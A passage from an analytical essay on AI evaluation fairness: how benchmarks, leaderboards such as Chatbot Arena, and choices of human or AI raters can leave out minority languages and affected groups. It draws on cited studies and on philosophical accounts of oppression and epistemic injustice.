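A power test has no passing mark, so a company can't optimise for it as it can for a ratio. But the company can answer all four questions in polished prose and change nothing, as American agencies can with environmental reviews. Ragnedda and Ruiu partly address this by asking that affected communities have a say in a system's goals before anyone uses it. They also want public bodies' contracts with vendors to require access to documentation, change logs and independent testing. These requirements are easier to enforce than a duty to reflect, because an outsider can check whether the contract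 includes them.

The EU's AI Act requires some organisations that use high-risk systems to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, but only encourages them to involve the people affected "where appropriate". The EU has postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, and those for hiring software now start in December 2027. Ragnedda and Ruiu want legislators to use the delay to make participation compulsory for the most consequential public uses. Until the duties start, a European job applicant rejected by hiring software will have to rely mainly on older discrimination and data protection laws.

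## Whom benchmarks and leaderboards leave out

An audit examines one product, so gaps in the audit mainly affect the people whom that product scores. Gaps in benchmarks and leaderboards can affect more people, because developers everywhere use these tools to decide what to improve next.

AI evaluation can leave people out at several points. A benchmark may contain no questions in Asante Twi, a language of Ghana. A Ghanaian university may have little chance in a ranking that favours companies with more money and better access. The people who choose what to test may never ask Twi speakers what they want from a chatbot. These problems need separate remedies, because adding Twi questions to the benchmark would not help the university compete or give Twi speakers a say in what the questions are about.

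### How an average hides a minority

A test can also include a group whose results hardly affect the overall score. Suppose two models are tested on a set of questions, 90 per cent in a majority language and 10 per cent in a minority language.

| | Majority-language questions | Minority-language questions | Overall score | Score if both languages count equally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model X | 90% | 40% | 85% | 65% |
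| Model Y | 85% | 80% | 84.5% | 82.5% |

Model X leads the ranking by half a point, although Model Y is twice as accurate for minority speakers. If *w* is the minority language's share of the questions, X's lead is

5 × (1 − *w*) − 40 × *w* = 5 − 45*w*,

so X wins whenever the minority language makes up less than a ninth of the test.

The same arithmetic affects which language developers work on next. Improving a model by one point in the majority language raises its overall score by 0.9, while a one-point improvement in the minority language raises it by 0.1. A developer who only wants to climb the ranking has reason to work on the minority language only if a point there takes less than a ninth of the effort. It will usually take more than that, because there is less text to train on.

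Counting languages equally isn't neutral either, since a language with 10,000 speakers would then count as much as Hindi. If 90 per cent of a company's customers speak the majority language, 85 per cent is a fair estimate of how often Model X will answer its customers correctly. A public health service, which has to treat everyone, might require at least 70 per cent in every language, and would reject Model X however the languages were weighted. Both buyers need a separate score for each language, which an overall figure doesn't provide.

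Averages are even harder to interpret when the parts of a test concern different things. Raji, Bender and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), repeat an example from the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff. An accuracy of 80 per cent may be good enough for sorting irises into species, but someone who plans to eat a mushroom would want at least 99 per cent when checking that it is safe.

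### What the questions are about

Raji and colleagues object mainly to benchmarks that people treat as measures of a general ability, such as "visual understanding". Their paper's title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. He walks through several oddly chosen rooms, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

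One example Raji and colleagues give is ImageNet, a huge set of labelled photographs that shaped research on image recognition. Its creators said it offered "the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world". But 45 per cent of the pictures in the 2011 version came from the United States and only 1 per cent from China. Other researchers found that a version built from Hindi searches would look very different, even for words such as "wedding" and "spice". Raji and colleagues don't think adding pictures would solve this, because no dataset can cover everything. They want benchmarks for specific tasks instead.

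Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, looked for similar skews in text. They chose 30 benchmarks that researchers often cited or developers often used to test leading models, and read the papers introducing them. For 20 of the benchmarks, they also matched the people and places in the questions to Wikidata, a public database of facts such as gender, religion and location.

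The United States accounted for 56 per cent of the named locations in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions taken from Google searches, and the United Kingdom for 9 per cent. Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religious labels in 14 of the 15 datasets that had enough such labels to compare. In CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, 179 questions contained "he", "man" or "his", and 49 contained "she", "woman", "her" or "hers". All but one of the 30 benchmarks were entirely in English, and only 12 of the papers mentioned this.

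These figures describe what the questions mention, not how well any model answers them. A model could do badly on BoolQ's American questions and well on questions about Ghana, but nobody would learn that from BoolQ. Some of the skew is to be expected, since people who search in English are likely to ask about English-speaking countries. It becomes a problem when a company cites such a test as evidence that its model knows about the world.

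Kraft and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks are skewed because their makers are too alike. The benchmark papers gave too little information to test this. None reported the age, gender or ethnicity of the people who wrote or labelled the questions, and the four that gave a country or region named only the United States, Canada or North America. None of the 30 benchmarks was designed to represent society better.

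### Tests translated from English

The obvious way to include more people is to translate existing tests. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 multilingual benchmarks with 242 datasets covering 219 languages. Counting each language in each dataset separately, 56 per cent of the material was translated from English, 36 per cent was originally written in the language it tested, and the rest was partly adapted.

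The survey also found that a language may be on the list but tested on very few tasks. Benchmarks typically covered 14 kinds of task for the ten languages with the most digital resources, but only one to three for 160 languages with few resources, often translation or judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. There are almost no safety tests in those 160 languages, so a company could release a chatbot in one of them without any public evidence of whether it refuses dangerous requests.

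Translated tests can also mislead. In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) checked FLORES+, a translation benchmark with more than 200 languages, in Asante Twi, Japanese, Jinghpaw and South Azerbaijani. Human assessors judged many of the translations to be below the benchmark's claimed 90 per cent quality standard. The original sentences were also often too specialised and too closely tied to the English-speaking world. Translation software trained on good, natural text did poorly on FLORES+ but improved considerably on a test closer to its training text, so a team could build something useful for one of these languages and still score badly on the benchmark.

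Tests originally written in a language seem to match users' preferences more closely than translated tests do, at least in Chinese. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' benchmark scores with users' preferences. The correlation was 0.68 for CMMLU, an exam written for Chinese, but only 0.47 and 0.49 for two translations of the English exam MMLU.

Even a well-written test in the right language may measure something other than skill in that language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) examined a translated mathematics test and INCLUDE, a set of exam questions from many countries. Models' rankings on the translated test closely matched those on an English mathematics test (a correlation of 0.94), and their rankings on INCLUDE matched those on an English knowledge test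 (0.83). Neither test predicted which models users preferred. A developer could therefore report progress in dozens of languages after improving only its model's mathematics.

Skorobogat and colleagues propose having a model translate a passage into another language and back, then checking what has changed. Open models scored above 88 out of 100 on widely used languages and below 50 on languages with few resources. A score below 80 normally means a person should check the translation. But their correlations come from only six models, two versions each of three products. They also compared their method with users' preferences only in widely used languages such as French and Japanese, not in the languages with few resources, where it is most needed.

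Developers seem to give multilingual tests little prominence. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) catalogued the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing new models in 2025. Only one of the 15 most popular was a test of languages other than English, and it was a translation of MMLU.

Benchmark builders face a trade-off between local content and language coverage, because writing a test about local life requires people who know it, while translating an existing test is much cheaper. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that the benchmarks with the most local content covered few languages. Yet sub-Saharan Africa had the highest share of material originally written in the language tested, mainly because researchers had built datasets for African languages, so a region's lack of resources evidently doesn't rule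 out good tests.

### Unequal access to a public ranking

Chatbot Arena ranks models by votes and so avoids fixed questions. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then gives each model a score *R* such that

P(model 1 beats model 2) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means that users should prefer the higher-ranked model about 64 per cent of the time.

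*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that large companies had an unfair advantage in the Chatbot Arena ranking. The researchers studied two million votes and 243 models from 42 providers, and found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models.

Choosing the highest-scoring of many versions can raise a score by luck alone. Suppose a company enters 27 equally good versions and chance moves each score up or down by about 5 points (one standard deviation). On average, the highest score will be about 10 points too high, an advantage that a university entering one model doesn't have.

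The companies also collected more data from comparisons involving their models. Google received an estimated 19.2 per cent of all the data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7 per cent between them, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9 per cent. The data consist of real users' questions and preferences, which developers can use for training. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. They also found that the site had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired, and that open models were more likely to be dropped.

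Arena, the organisation behind the ranking, disputes much of this. It says that its policy on private testing has been public since March 2024 and that any provider may test as many versions as the system has room for. It puts the bonus from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says that the bonus disappears as new users vote. A model with an 11-point lead would win about 51.6 per cent of comparisons instead of half. Arena also objects that the training experiment doesn't show what would happen in the live ranking, because ArenaHard uses 500 stored questions and an AI judge. It says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

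Arena says open models make up 40.9 per cent of its ranking, not 8.8 per cent. But the two categories of open model in *The Leaderboard Illusion* add up to 38.6 per cent of the data, so this disagreement seems to be mostly about what counts as open.

Arena's point about equal rules is less convincing, because a rule that lets everyone test 27 versions mainly helps companies that can afford to train that many. Arena points out that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Cohere is an AI company that employs several of the study's authors and has its own models in the ranking, so the authors have a stake in the result, as they acknowledge. But they say Cohere had done no private testing until they began it for the study, so those nine tests are weak evidence of how Arena usually treats smaller companies.

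Arena has promised to label retired models. If a provider tested more than ten versions at once, Arena will also mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in. This should deal with most of the boost a score gets by luck when a provider tests many versions, but companies with the most popular models would still collect the most data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends further changes, including a public limit on how many versions a provider can test privately at once, perhaps three, and a ban on withdrawing bad scores.

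### Four faces of oppression

In *The Benchmark Trap*, published in August 2026, Jason Branford and Angelie Kraft combine complaints like these into a single moral argument. (Kraft also led the study of question-answering benchmarks.) They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who thought that oppression could be unintended, because ordinary practices can systematically limit what some groups can do and become. Branford and Kraft find four of Young's five "faces" of oppression in benchmarking, and think benchmarks contribute only indirectly to the fifth, violence.

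Each of the four arguments combines a factual premise with a moral one.

| | Factual premise | Moral premise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploitation | Many people work to improve scores on shared tests, and large companies collect most of the benefit. | It is unjust if one group's work routinely enriches a more powerful group. |
| Marginalisation | Popular tests neglect some people's languages and lives, and competing on them takes expensive computers. | It is unjust to shut people out of useful participation in something that affects them. |
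| Powerlessness | Researchers and users have to accept scores whose terms they cannot change. | People should have a say in the standards that govern their work and choices. |
| Cultural imperialism | Tests based on one culture's knowledge pass as neutral. | It is unjust to treat one group's outlook as universal and everyone else's as a deviation. |

The argument about exploitation fits Chatbot Arena's voters fairly well. They are unpaid, and the companies with the most popular models receive the most data, although voters get free use of those models. The argument may fit paid data workers better, because their pay is low and their work is insecure. It is weaker for researchers, who, according to Branford and Kraft, have to improve a narrow set of public scores. Baack and colleagues found that 63.2 per cent of the benchmarks in their catalogue appeared in only one developer's announcements.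 This suggests that companies choose tests that suit them more than they force everyone to use the same ones. Companies also write many of the tests. Of the people who created the benchmarks from 2025, 49.3 per cent worked in industry and 33 per cent at universities.

Marginalisation has the best support, because of the evidence on languages. Branford and Kraft add that biased tests lead to biased models, since developers won't pay to collect data that cannot raise their scores. This is plausible, and the example of Models X and Y shows how the incentive works. But nobody seems to have measured how much models would improve in neglected languages if the tests were better. Companies would still have little text to train on and few customers to sell to. The claim about poorer laboratories is harder to judge. Branford and Kraft reject the reply that some research is simply expensive, because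 they think benchmarks themselves have made expensive models the standard of progress. But benchmarks can't be the only reason for the expense, since larger models have often been more useful to customers too.

Calling researchers powerless stretches Young's idea too far. Young described workers who take orders, have little room for judgement and get little respect outside work, and contrasted them with professionals. Branford and Kraft admit that AI researchers look like professionals and aren't powerless in an absolute sense, but argue that they must still compete on terms they didn't set or risk damaging their careers. That is a real constraint, but a well-paid researcher can change jobs, publish a rival benchmark or criticise the old one in print. Someone who labels data for a few dollars an hour usually can't. Doctors and engineers also work to standards they didn't choose, and few people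 would call them oppressed for it.

Users are a better example of people whom benchmarks and leaderboards leave out. A hospital manager who buys the top-ranked model has no practical way to check the ranking. She can't check a medicine's clinical trials either, but a regulator does that for her. Her complaint about AI is strongest where no independent body checks the rankings.

The charge of cultural imperialism also applies to some tests more than others. It fits a quiz that is presented as a measure of world knowledge but is mostly about America. Labelling that quiz "American general knowledge" would answer part of the charge. The charge hardly fits mathematics and programming, because a valid proof is valid in every country. Ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks that Baack and colleagues list include mathematics. A critic could still make a separate complaint about priorities, by asking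 why developers advertise mathematics so much more than, say, giving sound medical advice in Twi.

### Does the argument need doubts about AI?

Branford and Kraft are also sceptical about what AI can do. They say that people should distrust claims of "human-like" reasoning because the companies making them profit from them, and that many prominent benchmarks mostly mislead the public. They point out that OpenAI secretly funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and then used it to advertise a new model, with only a verbal agreement not to train on the questions. They also cite Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit".

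Such cases are a reason to distrust particular scores, but by late 2026 the general doubt is hard to defend. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test that Branford and Kraft single out, the best score was 8 per cent in early 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. New mathematics provides evidence that doesn't depend on benchmarks. The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for proof-checking software.

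Most of the argument about injustice doesn't depend on doubts about how capable AI is. If anything, the injustice matters more when AI works well, because a Twi speaker loses more by being left out of an excellent medical chatbot than a useless one. Unequal access to rankings and having no say in what they measure are just as objectionable if the winning models really are the best. The claim that benchmark scores lead the public to see abilities that aren't there does depend on those doubts. The recent results also count against the suggestion that benchmarks are holding AI research back, though other priorities might have served more people.

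### Who chooses the tests, and who could change them

Small, reasonable decisions can exclude nearly everyone from choosing what a benchmark tests. GLUE, an influential benchmark of "general language understanding", began with about 30 proposals that its creators collected in an informal survey of colleagues. According to Raji and colleagues, the creators then dropped tasks mainly for practical reasons, such as licensing problems, awkward formats and too little room for improvement. The resulting benchmark was only in English and reflected what one profession found interesting.

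Branford and Kraft call the injustice "avoidable", a term they take from the philosopher Maeve McKeown. An avoidable structural injustice is one that powerful people could end, whether or not they intended it, as rich countries could end homelessness. The term is fair where change is cheap. A company that has already run a test in 14 languages can publish all 14 scores at almost no extra cost. Writing good new tests for 160 languages would take money and many skilled speakers, but the largest developers could share the cost.

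They would also like communities to run their own evaluations and keep the benefits, and regulators to provide forums for debating what makes a system good. This would give the Twi speakers in the opening example control over how systems are evaluated, which extra test questions cannot do. But if every community uses its own test, models become hard to compare across communities, and small communities may have few people with time to do the work. Someone would also have to decide who speaks for each community.

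### The case for shared tests

Shared tests can protect people with little power by letting outsiders check a company's claims about its product. Before the US government began its FERET programme for face recognition in 1993, developers mostly reported results on their own pictures, so buyers had no sound way to compare systems. *Gender Shades* could embarrass three large companies because it tested all their products on the same photographs. Today organisations such as Epoch AI run benchmarks themselves instead of relying on developers' figures, although Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns that details such as prompt wording can make scores hard to compare.

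Benchmarks can also help newcomers. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the basic method as letting developers do anything they like with the training data, then ranking their models on separate test data. A small team with a good idea can therefore beat a famous laboratory without first persuading anyone that the idea is important. Small teams benefit less when training a competitive model costs millions, but without shared tests they would have even less to show.

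Evaluators can test models for fairness without ranking them. *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness* (Wang, Hertzmann and Russakovsky, 2024) recommends publishing a set of results side by side with no total score. In its example of software that describes photographs, some blind users want a description to mention a person's apparent gender because it gives them useful social information, while transgender and non-binary people may object to software that guesses it. One test could reward correct guesses and another could reward not guessing, but the average of the two scores would not help anyone choose a model. With separate results, a company making a tool for blind users and a company indexing a photo library could reasonably pick different models.

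Buyers may still add up the numbers themselves, since a single ranking is quicker to read. Wang and colleagues accept rankings made for a particular use, as long as the people who make them explain which values they put first. They also suggest looking for ways around a conflict, such as asking the people in a photograph how they want the software to describe them.

Separate results would show that Model X fails minority speakers, but not how well it handles a language the test leaves out. Wang and colleagues want every test suite to come with a list of the harms it doesn't cover. A clinic in Ghana whose patients write in Twi could use a similar list of untested languages to see that it shouldn't rely on a model's high score.

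## Whose judgement counts as expert

Even a test written in Asante Twi needs someone to decide which answers are good. Evaluators can ask credentialed specialists such as doctors, company staff who write and apply safety rules, crowd raters hired through websites such as Prolific, or members of the groups that a system might insult or fail. They can also have another AI model judge the answers.

Some projects combine different kinds of expertise. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind red-teaming exercise in which medical professionals judged answers about health and fact-checkers judged answers about public affairs. When a red-teamer tried to make the model insult a demographic group, members of that group judged the result. In this project, lived experience (knowledge gained from being in the situation at issue) counted as expertise alongside academic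 and professional training.

The choice of raters matters little when a question has one answer that anyone can check. But when raters decide whether a remark is offensive, their answers become the ground truth by which the evaluator marks every AI system, so it matters a lot who they are.

### Knowledge, stake and proportion

Evaluators have three reasons to ask members of a group to judge a system's output. Members may know something that others don't, such as which harmless-looking phrases are coded insults. They may have a stake in the answer, since they will have to live with what the system says about them. Or the evaluator may want the panel to match the population, so that each group has a proportional share of the votes.

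Including members of an affected group for their knowledge calls for a different panel than including them for their stake in the outcome. Suppose a company wants 100 raters to judge remarks about a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population. A proportional panel would include two raters from the group. If the reason is knowledge, the company should recruit members until new ones stop noticing anything new, and an outsider who has studied the relevant slurs could also qualify. If the reason is stake, an outsider's knowledge doesn't help, and members should have a large say even if everyone could have predicted their answers. Weidinger and colleagues appeal to both reasons, which is reasonable, but an evaluator who does so still has to decide what to do when a well-informed outsider disagrees with the people affected.

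People often call all of these panels "representative". In *Representation in AI Evaluations*, Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023) try to clarify the word. In statistics, a representative sample has the same make-up as the population. In politics, a representative acts for other people and has some connection to them, such as an election. For AI tests, Bergman and colleagues want enough relevant material from each community, whatever its size, to show whether the system works there.

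Their example is software that detects hate speech in Portuguese. A random sample of Portuguese text would be mostly Brazilian, so it would be statistically representative but reveal little about Angola or Mozambique. It could also mislead, since one word for a queue in Portugal is a slur in Brazil. They are writing about test material, but the same reasoning applies to raters. A mostly Brazilian panel would mark that word as an insult even when a Portuguese writer meant a queue.

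### How a majority vote can erase a group's answer

Suppose ten people rate a remark about a minority. Two of them belong to the minority.

| | "Harmful" | "Harmless" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raters from the targeted group | 2 | 0 |
| Other raters | 1 | 7 |
| All raters | 3 | 7 |

If most raters label a remark "harmless" but both raters from the group it targets disagree, a dataset that goes by majority vote records "harmless" as the ground truth. A moderation system then loses a point for flagging the remark and gains one for ignoring it. If the dataset keeps only the final label, nobody who uses it can tell that both raters from the targeted group disagreed.

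Adding a few more minority raters wouldn't change the result. Let *g* be the minority's share of the panel, and suppose both sides keep voting as they did here. "Harmful" wins when

*g* × 1 + (1 − *g*) × 1/8 > 1/2,

which means that *g* has to be more than 3/7, or about 43 per cent. A panel that matches the population will almost never reach that for a minority.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that most labelling projects use only three to five raters per item. If a fifth of the available raters belong to the targeted group and the evaluator assigns raters at random, 51 per cent of three-person panels will have no member of the group, and only 10 per cent will have a majority from it.

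One alternative is to publish the two groups' answers separately, here 100 per cent and 12.5 per cent. This is the same idea as disaggregating a system's results, and it leaves readers to decide whose answer matters. But a company still has to block or allow the remark. It could give the two groups equal weight, which makes the average 56 per cent and the label "harmful", or let the targeted group decide.

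Instead of taking a vote, Weidinger and colleagues had two raters from the targeted group score each conversation on a four-point scale and explain their scores. If the scores were at least two points apart, a third member of the group read both explanations and gave another score. The researchers kept all three scores. This takes more work, but it can show whether raters disagree about the remark or only about the instructions. Some of the disagreement was about whether a fictional story could break the rules at all.

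### Measured differences between raters

DICES was an early attempt to measure how much the choice of raters matters. It had 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, and excluded 19 of the raters for careless work. A rater was counted as judging a conversation unsafe if they answered "yes" to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy.

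Google's own safety experts had also labelled the conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority in 34 per cent of cases. In 30 per cent the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4 per cent the reverse. The experts write the guidelines for raters, so they may have noticed breaches of policy that other people missed. Or they may simply have been more cautious than the public. The labels don't show which explanation is right, but a company that relied on the crowd's vote would have reported a much safer chatbot than one that relied on the experts. The chatbot is long out of date, but the finding may still be relevant because it concerns disagreement between people.

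*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the same data. A user said they were searching for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 23 Black raters, 70 per cent called this unsafe, compared with 36 per cent of the 25 White raters.

They picked that conversation as an illustration, so the gap isn't typical. Across 1,340 conversations and 252 raters from the United States and India, race made no clear difference to safety ratings on its own, but it did when combined with gender. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely. Some of these groups were small, with only 24 raters in the whole study listed as Asian but not South Asian.

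The table compares the lynching example with results from two other studies. It shows how often raters in the targeted group judged something harmful and how often other raters did.

| Material | Raters from the targeted group | Other raters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One chat about a lynching tree | 70% | 36% |
| Chatbot conversations tested for hate speech | 50% | 41% |
| Chatbot conversations tested for stereotypes | 44% | 41% |
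| Online abuse of one side in the abortion debate | 65% | 54% |
| Online criticism of one side in the abortion debate | 5% | 1% |

The second and third rows come from Weidinger and colleagues. The difference for stereotypes could easily be chance (*p* = 0.37). Across both kinds of conversation, members of the targeted group found a violation in 45 per cent of cases. For outsiders, the paper's text gives 30 per cent but one of its tables gives 39 per cent. The 39 per cent figure fits the separate results better. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly flattering stereotypes. This supports the argument from knowledge, since an outsider could easily miss both.

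The last two rows, from *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025), suggest that raters may instead overstate harm to their own group out of loyalty. People on both sides of the abortion debate flagged comments more often when their own side was the target, even though the comments about the other side were equivalent. But the same figures are consistent with people understating harm to their opponents, so a panel of outsiders isn't neutral either, and a gap between two groups of raters doesn't show which group is right.

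### When outsiders see more harm

In the voting example, a group's members are quicker to object than everyone else, but sometimes the reverse is true. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had 828 Americans rate 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and LGBTQ+ people. Three raters from the targeted group and three outsiders judged each post. The two sides disagreed on 27.5 per cent of the posts, and outsiders were more often the ones who called a post toxic, except when it was about Asian people.

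Outsiders can also do harm by labelling too much as offensive. A filter trained on their labels may delete a slur that a group's members have reclaimed and use among themselves, silencing the people it should protect. Suvarna and colleagues recommend using the targeted group's ratings as the gold standard.

The wording of the question may explain part of their result. Raters had to say whether a post would be toxic to the targeted group, so outsiders were guessing how other people would feel, and a cautious person who isn't sure will probably say "yes". The posts were also machine-written, and most came with machine-written replies, so the 27.5 per cent figure may not hold for real conversations.

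Other studies find that group membership predicts people's judgements of harm only roughly at best. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found that raters were more sensitive to hate against their own group, though not in every group. The effect was generally mild but was strong for transgender raters. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave AI-generated images higher harm scores than men did, but not because the images showed women.

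In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people score 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The content of the prompts explained 27.3 per cent of the variation in scores. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3 per cent, or 6.9 per cent when the analysis included combinations of traits. Race had no significant effect on its own. Raters with more experience of toxic behaviour online gave higher scores, one of the strongest effects of any trait.

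The figures for traits are low partly because the prompts ranged from completely benign to clearly dangerous, and most of the variation was between prompts. The prompts also covered many kinds of harm, so they are a weak test of who recognises an insult to a particular group. Still, the result suggests that an evaluator who wants raters with experience of online abuse should ask people whether they have had it rather than assume it from their race.

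### Ground truth as a product of choices

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data labelling from seven leading conferences. It argues that researchers manufacture ground truth rather than discover it, by deciding whom to recruit, what to ask and how to combine the answers. In one study it cites, developers could choose the make-up of a virtual jury, and changing it altered 14 per cent of decisions about whether a comment was toxic.

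Several choices they describe affect the labels before anyone counts votes. Workers who fear losing their pay may give the answer they think the client wants. People who check labels suggested by an AI model tend to accept any plausible suggestion. Evaluators also like to report high agreement between raters, and the easiest way to raise it is to drop the raters who disagree. Homan and colleagues, for instance, treated unusually frequent disagreement as one sign of an unreliable rater. They checked each flagged rater by hand before removing anyone, a sensible precaution because a rater with a rare but sincere view can look careless.

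The review's best example against relying on credentials is simplified text for people with intellectual disabilities, where academic and clinical experts frequently overestimated how much these readers would understand. A benchmark that used the experts' ratings as ground truth could give software full marks for text that its intended readers couldn't follow.

Munir and colleagues also claim that majority votes typically reproduce a Western, White, male perspective. The evidence from DICES and PluriHarms is too mixed to support that as a general rule. The review's search terms included "epistemic justice" and "positionality" as well as neutral ones such as "ground truth", so it probably over-represents papers that reflect its authors' concerns. Researchers can also give disagreement too much weight. The DICES researchers considered the work of nearly one in six of their original raters unusable,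 and keeping those ratings would not have made the dataset more just.

### Is it epistemic injustice?

Munir and colleagues describe the neglect of lived experience as a matter of epistemic justice. The philosopher Miranda Fricker, who made the term "epistemic injustice" well known in a 2007 book, uses it to mean wronging someone in their capacity as a person who knows things. She distinguishes two kinds.

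Testimonial injustice happens when prejudice about a speaker's identity leads a listener to believe them less than they deserve. Fricker's example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whose truthful evidence a White jury refuses to believe. An honest mistake about someone's reliability doesn't count, because it involves no prejudice.

Hermeneutical injustice happens when people can't make sense of an important experience, or explain it to others, because society lacks the concepts for it. It counts as an injustice only if those concepts are missing because people like them have had too little part in shaping society's concepts. Fricker's example is Carmita Wood, who left a job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. The term "sexual harassment" was not yet in use, so Wood could tell the benefits office only that she had left for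 personal reasons, and it turned down her claim.

The seven-to-three vote is not testimonial injustice under this definition. The two minority raters had as much credibility as anyone else, one vote each, and they lost. They can reasonably complain that the procedure wasted their knowledge, but nobody disbelieved them out of prejudice.

Choosing experts can come closer to testimonial injustice, which Fricker thinks can happen before anyone speaks, when prejudice stops others from asking for a person's view. Having clinicians rate simplified text fits this description if the evaluator assumes that people with intellectual disabilities have nothing useful to say about it, but not if the evaluator chooses clinicians because they are easier to recruit, though the benchmark will be just as bad. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson would count more cases, because she thinks institutions can create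 unfair differences in credibility without anyone being prejudiced, for example by relying on qualifications that some groups had little chance to get.

If a rating form asks only about threats and slurs, a rater has no way to report a flattering stereotype. This raises the question of hermeneutical injustice, in which society lacks the concepts people need to describe a harm. But the rater usually understands the problem and could explain it, so the gap is in the form. A comment box largely solves this. DICES offered raters an "other" option for each question, and Weidinger and colleagues asked raters to give reasons in their own words.

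Most complaints about the choice of raters are therefore better described as complaints about weak evidence or unfair procedure. Evaluators have good reason to act on them without first showing that anyone was prejudiced.

### Questions that experience doesn't answer

A critic can object that some questions have right answers that lived experience doesn't supply. A person with diabetes knows what low blood sugar feels like and whether a chatbot's advice is practical on a working day, but can't tell from that which dose of insulin is safe for someone else. Similarly, an applicant rejected by hiring software can't tell from that experience whether the software rejects more women than men. The objection is correct about such questions, and in line with it, the DeepMind exercise gave health questions to medical professionals.

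Credentials have the same limitation. The research on simplified text found that a medical degree doesn't show that its holder can judge whether patients will understand a leaflet. It is better to ask readers questions about what the text says than to choose between the clinicians' opinion of it and the readers' own.

The question "Is this remark harmful?" is harder to answer because it combines several questions. One is how people in the targeted group react, and their own reports are the best evidence of that. Another is how much offence a website should tolerate. Members of the group have a strong stake in the answer, but so do other users, including those whose posts the website would delete. An evaluator who asks both questions at once can't tell whether raters disagree about the facts or about the policy.

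### One member as the voice of a group

Evaluators who recruit only one member of a group may treat that person's answer as the group's. In the lynching example, 30 per cent of the Black raters did not call the conversation unsafe, so an evaluator who had asked one Black rater at random would have had a 30 per cent chance of recording a view that most of the others didn't share.

A vote is more likely to match the majority view of a group when more of its members take part. If 70 per cent of a large group think something is unsafe, a majority of three randomly chosen members will say so 78 per cent of the time, and a majority of nine 90 per cent. But even a vote that always matched the majority view would hide the other 30 per cent of the group, just as the vote of ten hid the minority. An evaluator can avoid this by publishing how many members took part and how they voted.

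Evaluators can also ask each rater "Does this offend you?" instead of "Would this offend Muslims?", so that no rater has to speak for nearly two billion people. This approach needs more raters to be informative, and if few members of the group are available, those few will have to read most of the abuse.

### AI models as judges

AI judges cost less than people and can rate far more material. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues used an AI judge to score 48,540 simulated conversations on whether chatbots supported or undermined their users' well-being. Experts helped write the criteria and reviewed a sample of the scores.

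Models agree with one another more than people do about which stereotypes are harmful. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) had 23 models write roughly 650,000 stories in ten languages. The study found 1,580 links between characters' traits that came up unusually often, such as Jewish characters working in finance. The same models and 247 people in the United Kingdom then rated each link from 1 to 5 on whether it reinforced a harmful stereotype. The standard deviation of the ratings for each link averaged 0.61 among the models and 1.00 among the people.

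The models' average ratings varied more from one link to the next than the people's did (0.76 against 0.59), so the models weren't giving everything a similar score. They also agreed more than the people did on which links were worse, and in that sense they were more consistent judges.

But judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Compared with the human raters, the models underestimated the harm of stereotypes about age, religion, immigration, education and income, and slightly overestimated it for gender. The differences were small, at most about 0.3 points, but the pattern was similar across companies, so adding more models to the panel wouldn't correct it. Education and income were also among the most common traits in the harmful stereotypes the models wrote, so a company that asked a model to check its own stories would often be relying on it to judge stereotypes whose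 harm it underestimates.

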